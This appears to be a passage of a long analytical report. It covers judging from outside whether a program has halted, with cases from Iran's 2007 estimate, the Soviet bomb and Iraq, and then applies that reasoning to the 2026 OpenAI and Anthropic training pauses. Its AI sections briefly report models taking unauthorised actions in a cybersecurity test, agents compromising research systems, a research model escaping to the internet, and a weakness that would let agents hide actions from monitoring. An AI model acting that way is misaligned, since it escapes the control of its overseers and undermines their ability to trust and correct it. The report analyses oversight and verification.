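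The bombing damaged or destroyed the known enrichment plants and lengthened the estimate to between nine months and a year. Two months of war in 2026 did not change it further. Inspectors still could not verify where the 440 kg was. The unchanged estimate suggests that the United States would have to remove or destroy that stockpile to delay a weapon much longer.

Reports about Iran's intentions have since become more worrying. American intelligence agencies believe that the new Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, wants a warhead that could fit on a long-range missile, according to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. Officials cautioned that much of their information about his views predates the war. If he ordered a restart, the 2007 finding about his father's decision would still be true but would no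 longer describe the current program.

### Lessons for wording

Treverton thinks the agencies answered a narrower question than the one officials cared about, which was how worried they should be about Iran's nuclear activities as a whole. He suggests the agencies could have covered the military and civilian work together. If that was too complicated, he thinks they should at least have opened with a prominent warning that the main finding did not apply to the civilian program. Instead, the title described the estimate as an assessment of Iran's "nuclear intentions and capabilities", and readers had to find the exclusion of the civilian program in a footnote.

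The agencies could have fixed much of this in the first sentence by writing that Iran was still developing the enrichment capacity that would determine how soon it could have a weapon, but had halted its work on designing one in fall 2003. They already believed both points, and Ahmadinejad would have found it harder to call that sentence a victory. Their rule of opening with whatever had changed worked well for officials who remembered the 2005 assessment, but readers who had never seen it needed to know first what had stayed the same.

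McConnell concluded that the government should avoid publishing key judgements, and that analysts should write them with full context in case they were published. Treverton thinks it safest to assume that they will become public. If the 2007 key judgements had leaked while still secret, officials would have found them even harder to explain. For a time in the 1990s, a small staff at the Council wrote a separate "president's summary", which was faithful to the estimate but did not have to follow its structure. Treverton thinks analysts could use something similar to give the public more context. He also recommends a regular channel for warning an administration which conclusions are coming. He does not expect these measures to stop people from quoting an estimate selectively for political ends.

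Hadley wanted to change how agencies present uncertainty. An expression such as "moderate confidence" indicates how good the evidence is for a finding, but not how much the finding matters. He proposed a pie chart of everything the United States would like to know about an issue, with larger slices for more important questions and a clear indication of how much the agencies knew about each. For Iran in 2007, the slice for weapons work would have been significant, but smaller than the one for enrichment. Another option is a graph with an event's probability on one axis and its importance on the other.

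Either would have made the first sentence much harder to misread, but somebody has to decide how important each question is. Enrichment deserved the larger slice for anyone asking how soon Iran could have a weapon. The halt in weapons work was probably more informative for anyone asking whether Iran's leaders had decided to build one, because enrichment could also have been for civilian use. If analysts choose the sizes, critics can accuse them of making policy, as Phillips did even without a chart. It might work better if the officials who request an estimate set the sizes before they see the findings, and the analysts then filled in what they know.

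## Judging from outside whether a program has stopped

American intelligence agencies took about four years to learn that Iran had halted its weapons work, even though they were looking hard. Outsiders rarely see a program stop. More often they notice only that expected signs of activity are missing, or that one kind of work has ended while another continues. Analysts can use probability theory to calculate how much either observation should change their minds.

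### When there is nothing to see

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a foreign program has stopped at 30%, and a year then passes without any sign of activity. If the program has stopped, the chance of a silent year is 95%, with the other 5% covering false alarms such as a baseless rumour. To work out how much the silence should change the 30% estimate, the analyst also has to estimate how often outsiders would notice a program that was still running.

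*Bayes' rule* combines these numbers. The analyst multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the chance of the evidence if that explanation were true, then divides each result by the total. If outsiders would notice a running program 40% of the time, they would miss it 60% of the time, and the calculation is:

probability of a stop = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 40%

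If they would notice it 90% of the time, the 0.60 becomes 0.10 and the answer is 80%. A quiet year is strong evidence only if activity would probably have been noticed, so an analyst who reports "no sign of activity" should also say how visible any activity would have been.

If outsiders missed a program in the first year because it was in a tunnel nobody knew about, they will probably miss it again in the second, so another silent year adds almost no evidence that it has stopped. With the 40% detection rate, repeating the calculation raises the probability of a stop from 40% to 52%, but this assumes that each year brings an independent chance to detect the program.

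A state may also hide a program so well that silence is 95% likely whether the program is running or not. The probability that the program has stopped then stays at 30%, because silence is evidence neither that it has stopped nor that it is still running.

### When one part of the work stops

A visible halt in part of a program has at least three possible explanations. The government may have abandoned the program, it may be keeping the option open without having decided to build anything, or it may be racing to finish and have stopped only work that can wait. The table uses invented numbers. It starts with equal probabilities for the three explanations and updates them twice, first when outsiders see the halt and then when they see that work on the pacing requirement is continuing.

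| | Abandoned | Keeping the option open | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of the halt under this explanation | 1 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Probability after seeing the halt | 61% | 36% | 3% |
| Chance that the pacing work continues | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Probability after seeing both | 14% | 79% | 7% |

The halt alone makes abandonment look like the most likely explanation, but the continuing work reverses that conclusion. It barely helps to separate the other two explanations, though, because a government would very probably continue that work in either case. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a sudden speed-up.

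The 0.05 may be too low, because a racing program might well stop work that has plenty of slack and move the staff to the pacing requirement. If the chance of that were 0.3, the final probability of racing would be 31% instead of 7%.

The calculation also assumes that the two observations are independent under each explanation. For example, it assumes that an abandoned program that has halted its design work is no more likely to still be running its main plant than any other abandoned program. This may be wrong, because governments sometimes wind programs down in stages, and a large plant with thousands of workers tends to close last. If the chance of seeing an abandoned program's plant still running were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the result would be 45% for abandonment, 51% for keeping the option open and 4% for racing, making the first two about equally likely.

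### Techniques for checking the reasoning

Analysts seldom have numbers this definite, and intelligence agencies teach them several written procedures instead. The best known is *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which former CIA analyst Richards Heuer described in a 1999 book. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and every item of evidence, marks whether each item fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

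In the example above, the halt counts against racing and the continuing work counts against abandonment. Nothing counts against keeping the option open, so the technique gives the same answer as the calculation. It can go wrong when the explanations don't start out equally likely. If earlier evidence had put racing at 90% and the other two at 5% each, racing would still be the most probable explanation after both observations, at 57%, but an analyst who only counted the observations against each explanation would reject it.

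Agencies promoted the technique for years with very little testing, and it has performed poorly in tests since then. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had recently trained in the technique and used it to judge probabilities with colleagues from the same cohort who worked without it. The trained analysts' probabilities were less consistent with one another and marginally less accurate. Whitesmith (2019) found that the technique reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), who ran a randomized experiment with fifty analysts, point out in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that the technique departs from Bayes' rule when the starting probabilities are far from equal. This evidence gives no reason to trust the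 technique's final ranking, although the tasks were artificial and had known answers, and real analysts may gain something from being made to write down explanations they would otherwise have ignored.

A *list of indicators* sets out in advance what an outsider would expect to see if a particular explanation were true. If the explanation is that weapons work has restarted, candidates might include specialists leaving university posts and new guards at an old site. Writing the list early makes it harder to reinterpret events afterwards. A sign belongs on the list only if it is much more likely under one explanation than under the others. Many obvious candidates fail that test; new guards, for example, may be protecting something else.

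In an *assumptions check*, analysts write down what they are taking for granted, ask how they know it, and work out what would change if it were false. This seems sensible, but Dhami and colleagues note that there is little evidence on whether structured techniques in general work.

### Keeping probability and confidence apart

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets formal rules for how American intelligence agencies report their conclusions. It replaced a first version from June 2007. The directive ties words for probability to percentages: "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%), "likely" (55–80%), "very likely" (80–95%) and "almost certain" (95–99%). It also gives a parallel set of terms, such as "remote" and "probable", and analysts are supposed to keep to one set.

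The directive bases confidence on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and how well the analysts understand the topic. It forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two. An analyst has to say in one sentence that a restart is unlikely and in another how good the evidence is, rather than writing "we have high confidence that a restart is unlikely".

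The silent year shows why both are necessary. If the analyst doesn't know whether outsiders would notice a running program 40% or 90% of the time, and gives the two figures equal weight, the probability of a stop is 54%. That is a "roughly even chance", but one fact about detection could move it to 40% or to 80%, so confidence should be low. Another analyst who reached 54% from years of good data could reasonably report high confidence, because no single discovery would change the estimate much.

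The directive doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence. According to the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, agencies have therefore used the terms inconsistently. Two agencies that both report moderate confidence may not mean the same thing.

ODNI also requires analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on, explain what would follow if it were wrong, consider alternative explanations and name indicators that would change their judgement. Those requirements address mistakes American analysts had made, such as predicting a bomb later than it came and concluding that programs existed when they did not.

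### The first Soviet bomb

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates spent three years estimating when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article by a CIA historian, traces these estimates. In October 1946 the office expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and it repeated this on 24 August 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, the office's analysts named mid-1953 again more than three weeks after the test, three days before President Truman announced it.

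The analysts believed that uranium was the Soviet bottleneck. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2%. Western governments had also restricted exports of processing equipment. The analysts therefore concluded that neither captured German scientists nor espionage could help the Soviet program much. But the Soviet Union could substitute poor ore for rich ore by mining and processing more of it. By 1946 it was mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

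The analysts did have indirect evidence. Early in 1947 a source at a chemical plant in eastern Germany reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of a purified metal used in processing uranium. American factories made 3 to 5 tons of it a year. Aerial photographs from the war supported the source's production figures, and the shipments implied that the Soviet Union could make far more uranium metal than the analysts' estimate of its uranium reserves allowed. In June 1947 the analysts noted the contradiction but kept their estimate and concluded that the Soviet program was going badly.

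The CIA's July 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, raised the agency's figure for the uranium reserves because of new findings from geologists and from the field. These findings began to undermine the assumption, but the memorandum kept mid-1953 as the most probable date.

The analysts also had too little evidence to judge how the Soviet Union would make its plutonium, which it could do in either of two types of reactor. A July 1949 State Department memorandum reported definite proof of preparations for one type, which could not supply enough for a bomb before mid-1951. There were "not even low grade rumors" of a key material for the other, but the memorandum warned that this second type "cannot however be dismissed". The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reports that the plutonium for the first bomb did come from a reactor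 of this second type. By 1948 Soviet secrecy was so tight that CIA officers abroad reported no useful scientific information coming out at all, so the absence of rumours was very weak evidence against the second type.

A month after the test, Willard Machle, who was responsible for scientific intelligence at the CIA, told its director there had been an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence". He blamed estimates of uranium supply based entirely on prewar geological reasoning. A committee investigating the office had already criticised its lack of coordination in scientific intelligence.

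The office had stated its assumptions openly, and in 1946 it had called long-range estimates of this kind "at best educated guesswork". Steury observes that its later estimates became more precise and less accurate. An assumptions check in 1946 would have produced a good list, but the analysts needed to revisit it in 1947, when the shipments from Germany contradicted its most important entry.

### Iraq in 2002

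In October 2002, American agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program and had biological and chemical weapons. A presidential commission later reviewed these judgments, and its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, states, "These assessments were all wrong." Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991, a complete halt that American agencies had failed to recognise for more than a decade.

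An earlier mistake contributed to this one. In November 1990 the agencies had detected no formal, coordinated nuclear weapons program in Iraq, and judged that Iraq probably would not have a weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered a large program that was much closer to success than they had thought. They had inferred too much from the lack of evidence, and over the next decade they were determined not to do so again.

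Up to the end of 2000, the agencies still saw no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. Some sources described low-level theoretical research, while others said that all nuclear work had stopped. The agencies thought Iraq would need five to seven years after a restart to produce material for a weapon, but admitted in 1997 that they could not tell whether that period had already begun.

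In 2001, Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that they were for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, and the tubes matched those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a probable cover story, and so treated evidence against its theory as support for it.

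The commission blamed analysts for letting their suspicion of Iraq harden until they were in effect demanding proof that it had no weapons. It did not blame them for the suspicion itself, given Iraq's record of using chemical weapons and deceiving inspectors. Proof that Iraq had no weapons would have been almost impossible to get, because only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt work. Very few people may know of a decision to stop, whereas a running program has suppliers, buildings and staff that may reveal it.

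Several of the other fragments would have seemed like good indicators of a nuclear program. Iraq was reassembling former nuclear scientists, buying machine tools with civilian and military uses, and putting up buildings at a suspect site. Each could also be explained by something harmless or non-nuclear, and sources connected the equipment for that site with Iraq's missile program. The Department of Energy rejected the CIA's view of the tubes but still judged from the other fragments that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed.

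Some of the evidence was also less independent than it looked. Nearly everything the agencies had on mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission found that daily reports to the president on a single topic gave an impression of growing confirmation even when they all came from one source. Suppose analysts think a program has an even chance of existing, then receive a report that is three times as likely if the program exists as if it doesn't. That report raises the probability to 75%. Three such reports would raise it to 96% if they were independent, but three versions of the same report leave it at 75%.

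The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) reached similar conclusions. CNN (2004) quoted its finding that a "collective presumption" had led the agencies to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive. According to a summary by the political website OnTheIssues, the committee also described "layering", in which analysts based new judgements on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. If each of three steps in an argument has a 70% chance of being right, given that the earlier steps are right, the chance that all three are right is only 34%.

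### What outsiders can see of an AI program

An AI company is easier to observe than a secret weapons program in some ways, because large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of how to check for such training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that argues for halting the development of more capable AI. Their draft agreement would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model.

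The table gives their estimates of how long chip groups of different sizes would take to reach that limit, and their ratings of five ways other countries could find such a group. Sizes are in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Chips | Time to the limit | Satellites | Power use | Sales records | Inspections | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
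| 10,000 | 1.2 days | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | somewhat | no | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | no | no | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | no | no | very useful | somewhat | very useful |

People who want such an agreement to work based these ratings on their own judgement, not on a trial. They assumed that governments would cooperate and that manufacturers would disclose their records.

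Large data centres are the easiest part of a program to observe from outside. They have substations and transmission lines and give off heat that satellites can detect, and one with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city. Outsiders would almost certainly notice if a company were building another, so a lack of reports is good evidence that there is no new construction on that scale. But outsiders can't tell from power use whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company could stop all training and use the chips to serve customers, or stop serving customers and train twice as much, and look much the same from orbit.

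Better methods also make projects harder to find by satellite. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years, too few for satellites and power monitoring to work well.

Sales records show who bought chips, including government projects that used ordinary suppliers. They leave out smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. The records also show how much computing capacity a program has bought, but not whether it is using that capacity. A company that pauses training expects to restart, so it will usually keep its chips and may continue to order more.

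Hiring is also an unreliable sign of whether a program has stopped. Job advertisements can show that a company is starting work in a new area, and a wave of departures may be an early sign that it has dropped one. But companies can reassign staff without advertising, and most would keep their researchers through a pause. As AI models do more of the research, headcount will also become a less reliable measure of how much work is being done.

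Anyone can test a publicly released model, so product releases are excellent evidence of what a company had achieved by the time it finished the model. But releases lag behind the company's current work. It can go on releasing models for months after it stops training, and it can hold back a finished model while it trains the next.

Financial filings are more reliable than rumours about spending, at least for companies with publicly traded shares, because auditors check the accounts. But the filings come out weeks after the period they describe, and they generally combine spending on chips for research with spending on chips for customers. Companies without publicly traded shares usually publish much less.

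Inspectors therefore have to go inside a data centre to judge whether particular work has stopped. They can tell at once whether a building is a data centre, but according to Scher and colleagues, they need continuing physical access to learn what its chips are doing, because technical ways of checking chips remotely are at an early stage and a determined state could probably get around them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on the computing power for pretraining as a stand-in for the restrictions that governments would ideally want. If inspectors checked only that limit, a company could comply with it and still improve its finished models through reinforcement learning.

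Research on new methods is even harder to check, because a small team can do much of it with few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how countries could verify a ban on such work, and suggests that the ban might also have to cover research that would undermine verification, such as ways of training one model across many scattered sites. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Of these methods, only whistleblowing doesn't depend on someone already knowing where to look. But a lack of whistleblowers is hard to interpret, since it might mean that no banned research is happening or that nobody dares to report it.

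A company or country that lets inspectors in risks exposing its secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that who carries out the checks affects both that risk and whether governments will accept the arrangement, and that governments also need enough evidence to be sure of one another's compliance. Inspectors may also be unable to publish their best evidence, as with METR's review of Anthropic, in which case readers have to judge the inspectors' competence and independence instead.

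## Reading the AI training pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic between them halted or postponed parts of their AI training four times for safety or security reasons. These were partial halts, like Iran's in 2003. But Iran kept its halt secret and the AI companies announced theirs, so outsiders are more likely to overrate the companies' halts than to miss them. In August, Axios pointed out in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that "neither is stopping", although both companies were slowing some releases and OpenAI had paused some work.

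### Training, internal use and release

A company can stop training a model, stop its own staff from using it, or stop customers from getting it. Headline writers tend to call all three a pause, although each slows something different.

A halt in release mostly affects customers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models had been unavailable for several weeks because of American export controls, and that the government had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. During a halt like this the company still has the model, including any dangerous capabilities, and can go on improving it or using it for research.

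OpenAI described a halt in internal use in July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A few staff had been using a model trained for long-running tasks, and it failed in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused their access and built new tests. Such a halt can slow research if researchers were relying on the model as an assistant.

A halt in training leaves the company's finished models in use. One decision can combine all three kinds of halt. On 7 August, OpenAI first suspected that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused all internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. A White House official said that the company had also told the government it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

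### The four halts

OpenAI's summer pause, which the company described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents of its own. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model got limited access to the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model.

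| Halt | What stopped | What continued | How long | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Smaller training runs, tests, other research, work on products | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | Security tests using AI agents, and possibly pretraining | 11 days, until 1 October | OpenAI |
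| Anthropic, summer | Training in higher-risk environments | Other training | "Several weeks" | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for the next model | Smaller-scale research, sales of existing models | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Anthropic, in Amodei's essay and a share prospectus |

Reports differ on when OpenAI's September pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the research model's escape to 2 September, while IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) cites an OpenAI report that dates it to 20 September. OpenAI's October post, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, says that the company resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. NDTV's date may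 be missing a zero. OpenAI stopped the affected training run first and widened the pause afterwards, so some of the work probably stopped for fewer than 11 days.

The companies themselves are the only source for what stopped and when. In a pilot review of OpenAI's defences earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Such a review is useful evidence about security, but it can't show when training stopped.

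Accounts of Anthropic's summer pause also differ. Nolan writes that the company paused the training of unreleased models. Anthropic's post of 31 August describes a narrower pause of its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and a company can close some environments while it trains models in others.

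### Did the stopped work set the finishing date?

OpenAI has published figures that help answer this for its summer pause. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Until 6 August, most of the remaining reinforcement learning on Astra-class models was for testing the new safety and security measures. OpenAI therefore lost a good deal of its reinforcement learning work for about two and a half weeks.

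A different pattern followed the restrictions of 7 August, which applied specifically to Astra. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in these workloads, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI calls this consistent with substitution, and says researchers reported finding other uses for the chips. The data cover one week and one kind of training, and a chip that trains an older model may contribute less to progress than one that trains Astra. Even so, this is unusually direct evidence that a halt confined to one model mostly moves the work to other models.

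Research outside these training runs apparently continued at a high rate. In August, the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. This doesn't show that the pause was harmless, because the company had far more computing power than in 2025 and the count includes small experiments as well as large ones.

Reinforcement learning was one of the last stages of work on Astra, so a two-week stop would normally delay the model by about two weeks. But OpenAI would not release Astra without stronger safeguards, which it was still working on in the second half of August. If the safeguards would have taken that long anyway, they were the pacing requirement for the release, and the training could run somewhat late without delaying it.

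The largest run probably had less slack. OpenAI said it was for future versions of Astra, so those versions could not be finished without it. If the hold began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days. The delay to those versions may be shorter, because smaller runs continued and researchers could use what they learned from them to improve the large one.

Some of the new safeguards will continue to slow OpenAI after the pause. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. With a fixed number of chips, this would reduce the monitored work by about 17%, which over 12 weeks equals a complete two-week stop in that work. OpenAI can buy more chips, but a permanent overhead of this size could easily matter more than the pause.

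OpenAI's September pause was shorter than its summer one but covered more. The company says it resumed "internal inference" (running finished models) along with reinforcement learning on 1 October, so its researchers had lost some use of their best AI assistants as well as their training runs. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were putting in 3.1 working days for every day a human worked. If the researchers had to use weaker models during the 11-day pause, the work that continued would have slowed too.

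It is harder to say whether reinforcement learning was the pacing requirement in September. GPT-6.1 Astra was capable enough to release, but OpenAI held it back because of its unauthorised behaviour. More training in coding or mathematics would not have fixed that behaviour. But OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to correct how its models behave, so the pause may have delayed the fix.

Anthropic's summer pause can't be assessed this way without figures for how much training stopped and how much moved to safer environments. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so progress certainly continued, though it might have been even faster without the pause.

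Anthropic's pretraining delay is the clearest case of a halt in work that other work must wait for. A six-week postponement should delay the next model by up to six weeks. Anthropic had decided that before starting, it needed better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. These two requirements determined when pretraining could start.

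The company's overall delay should be shorter, because Amodei expects continuing smaller-scale research to recover some of the six weeks. Researchers can use the time to find better methods for the big run and to keep improving the existing models through reinforcement learning. Anthropic is also moving staff, which may have a more lasting effect. In recent months it transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and it is transferring more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If they stay there after January, the capability teams will be smaller than they would have been, even with pretraining under way.

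### What later releases and test scores can show

Astra began rolling out on 3 September, six days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run. This timing does not show that the pause made no difference, because the restarted run was for later versions and contributed nothing to the model that customers received that week. OpenAI had done most of the work on that model earlier, and what remained was largely testing and safeguards.

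Outsiders cannot tell how much the pause delayed Astra because they have no original release date to compare with 3 September. Axios noted on 7 August that the timing of the release was unclear even before the delay. The pause could have delayed the release by a month or not at all.

The same goes for Anthropic's products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Those models had already been through pretraining, so Anthropic could have released them on the same dates whether it postponed the next model by six weeks or by a year. The release dates therefore don't support the inference in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that the pretraining delay did little to set the company back. Any gap the delay causes in Anthropic's releases will come when the postponed model would otherwise have been ready.

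A capability index has the same problem, since it can include only models that someone has tested, and the model that Anthropic postponed does not exist yet. A short pause would also be hard to detect in the scores of existing models. Suppose the best score on an index normally rises by 15 points a year. A two-week halt in all progress would then leave it about 0.6 points lower than it would have been, and a six-week halt about 1.7 points lower. Companies release new models at irregular intervals, and a single model can raise the best score by more than that or hardly at all.

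The underlying rate of progress is also changing. If AI assistance doubles a company's speed in the same year that it stops work for three weeks, the index will show a large acceleration, which will make the 6% lost to the halt hard to detect. To measure that loss, an analyst would need several new models from each company and a good estimate of how fast the models would have improved without the halts.

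### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also trying out a limit on using new models in its own research. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. During that time, staff may use the model for safety and security research if the company has found it safe to use internally.

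The rule targets recursive self-improvement. Amodei distinguishes mild forms, such as a model writing code to filter data, from a "full" form in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. A waiting period gives human researchers time to study each new model before it helps build the next. He presents the 14 days as a small first step. He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, and to let a government agency extend the period.

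The wait halts one kind of internal use. Researchers can keep using the old model, so they lose time only to the extent that the new model is a better assistant. Suppose a company would work 25% faster with the new model. In a 14-day wait, it does work that would take 11.2 days with the new model, so it loses 2.8 days. Five such waits would add up to a loss of two weeks.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has modelled the rule in more detail. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are the middle values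 of very wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait are also based on the assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland considers generous.

That assumption raises the rule's largest open question, which is what counts as a new model that advances the frontier. A company that updates its best model every week might treat each version as too small a step to start the 14-day period. The period begins when training ends, so it is also unclear whether researchers may use a copy saved partway through training.

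It is also hard to separate safety research from work on capabilities, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself. Some cases are easy, but an assistant that finds bugs in the training software while working for a safety team improves that software for everyone. The rule might also overlap with what Anthropic already does. If its staff normally test a new model for two weeks before letting researchers use it, a 14-day wait would change very little. An embedded evaluator with access to internal records could answer most of these questions fairly quickly.

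### Is six weeks a lot?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". He points out that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

Lifland's group estimates that the same six-week postponement will delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is short because, in the group's model, research continues while pretraining is postponed, and research does much more than pretraining to determine when AI systems can automate AI development.

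These two estimates are compatible because Amodei is talking about Anthropic's position in a race, which depends on when its next model is ready, while Lifland is talking about when anyone will have dangerous AI. A company can lose a good part of its lead to a delay that barely changes when the world reaches a given capability.

Safety depends more on the second date, and a delay of six weeks, about a ninth of a year, looks small by Amodei's own standard. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave alignment work "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He did not claim that this one delay would be enough, and he has said he will extend it if the improvements are not good enough by January. But gaining a year would take many more delays like it, at several companies.

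The AI Futures Project wants a much larger pause. Lifland argues that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he thinks the companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing. He expects that learning to build superintelligent AI safely will take many years, much longer than the American lead, so any adequate slowdown has to include China.

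Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He uses "pacing" to mean that training continues, but companies take enough time to make their models safe and have outsiders check this.

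Much of the disagreement is about how long the safety problems will take to solve. The United States could perhaps slow down by itself and stay ahead if they take a year or two, but not if they take ten. Nobody has strong evidence on this, so Amodei and Lifland both have to rely on judgement.

They also disagree about what to restrict. Amodei would have the government block training or release when a model reaches a certain capability without matching safeguards. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. OpenAI's August figures give some support to a cap, at least as a way of slowing progress, because most of the chips moved to other models when restrictions applied to one. A cap on all research would have prevented that, though a company could still use the chips to serve customers and earn money to spend later. A cap would also slow research on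 models that pose little danger, which blocking by capability is meant to avoid.

### Can anyone check the dates?

Tech Trenches raises the more basic objection that people outside Anthropic never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. A company could schedule a run for January, say it had been due in November, and get credit for a delay that never happened.

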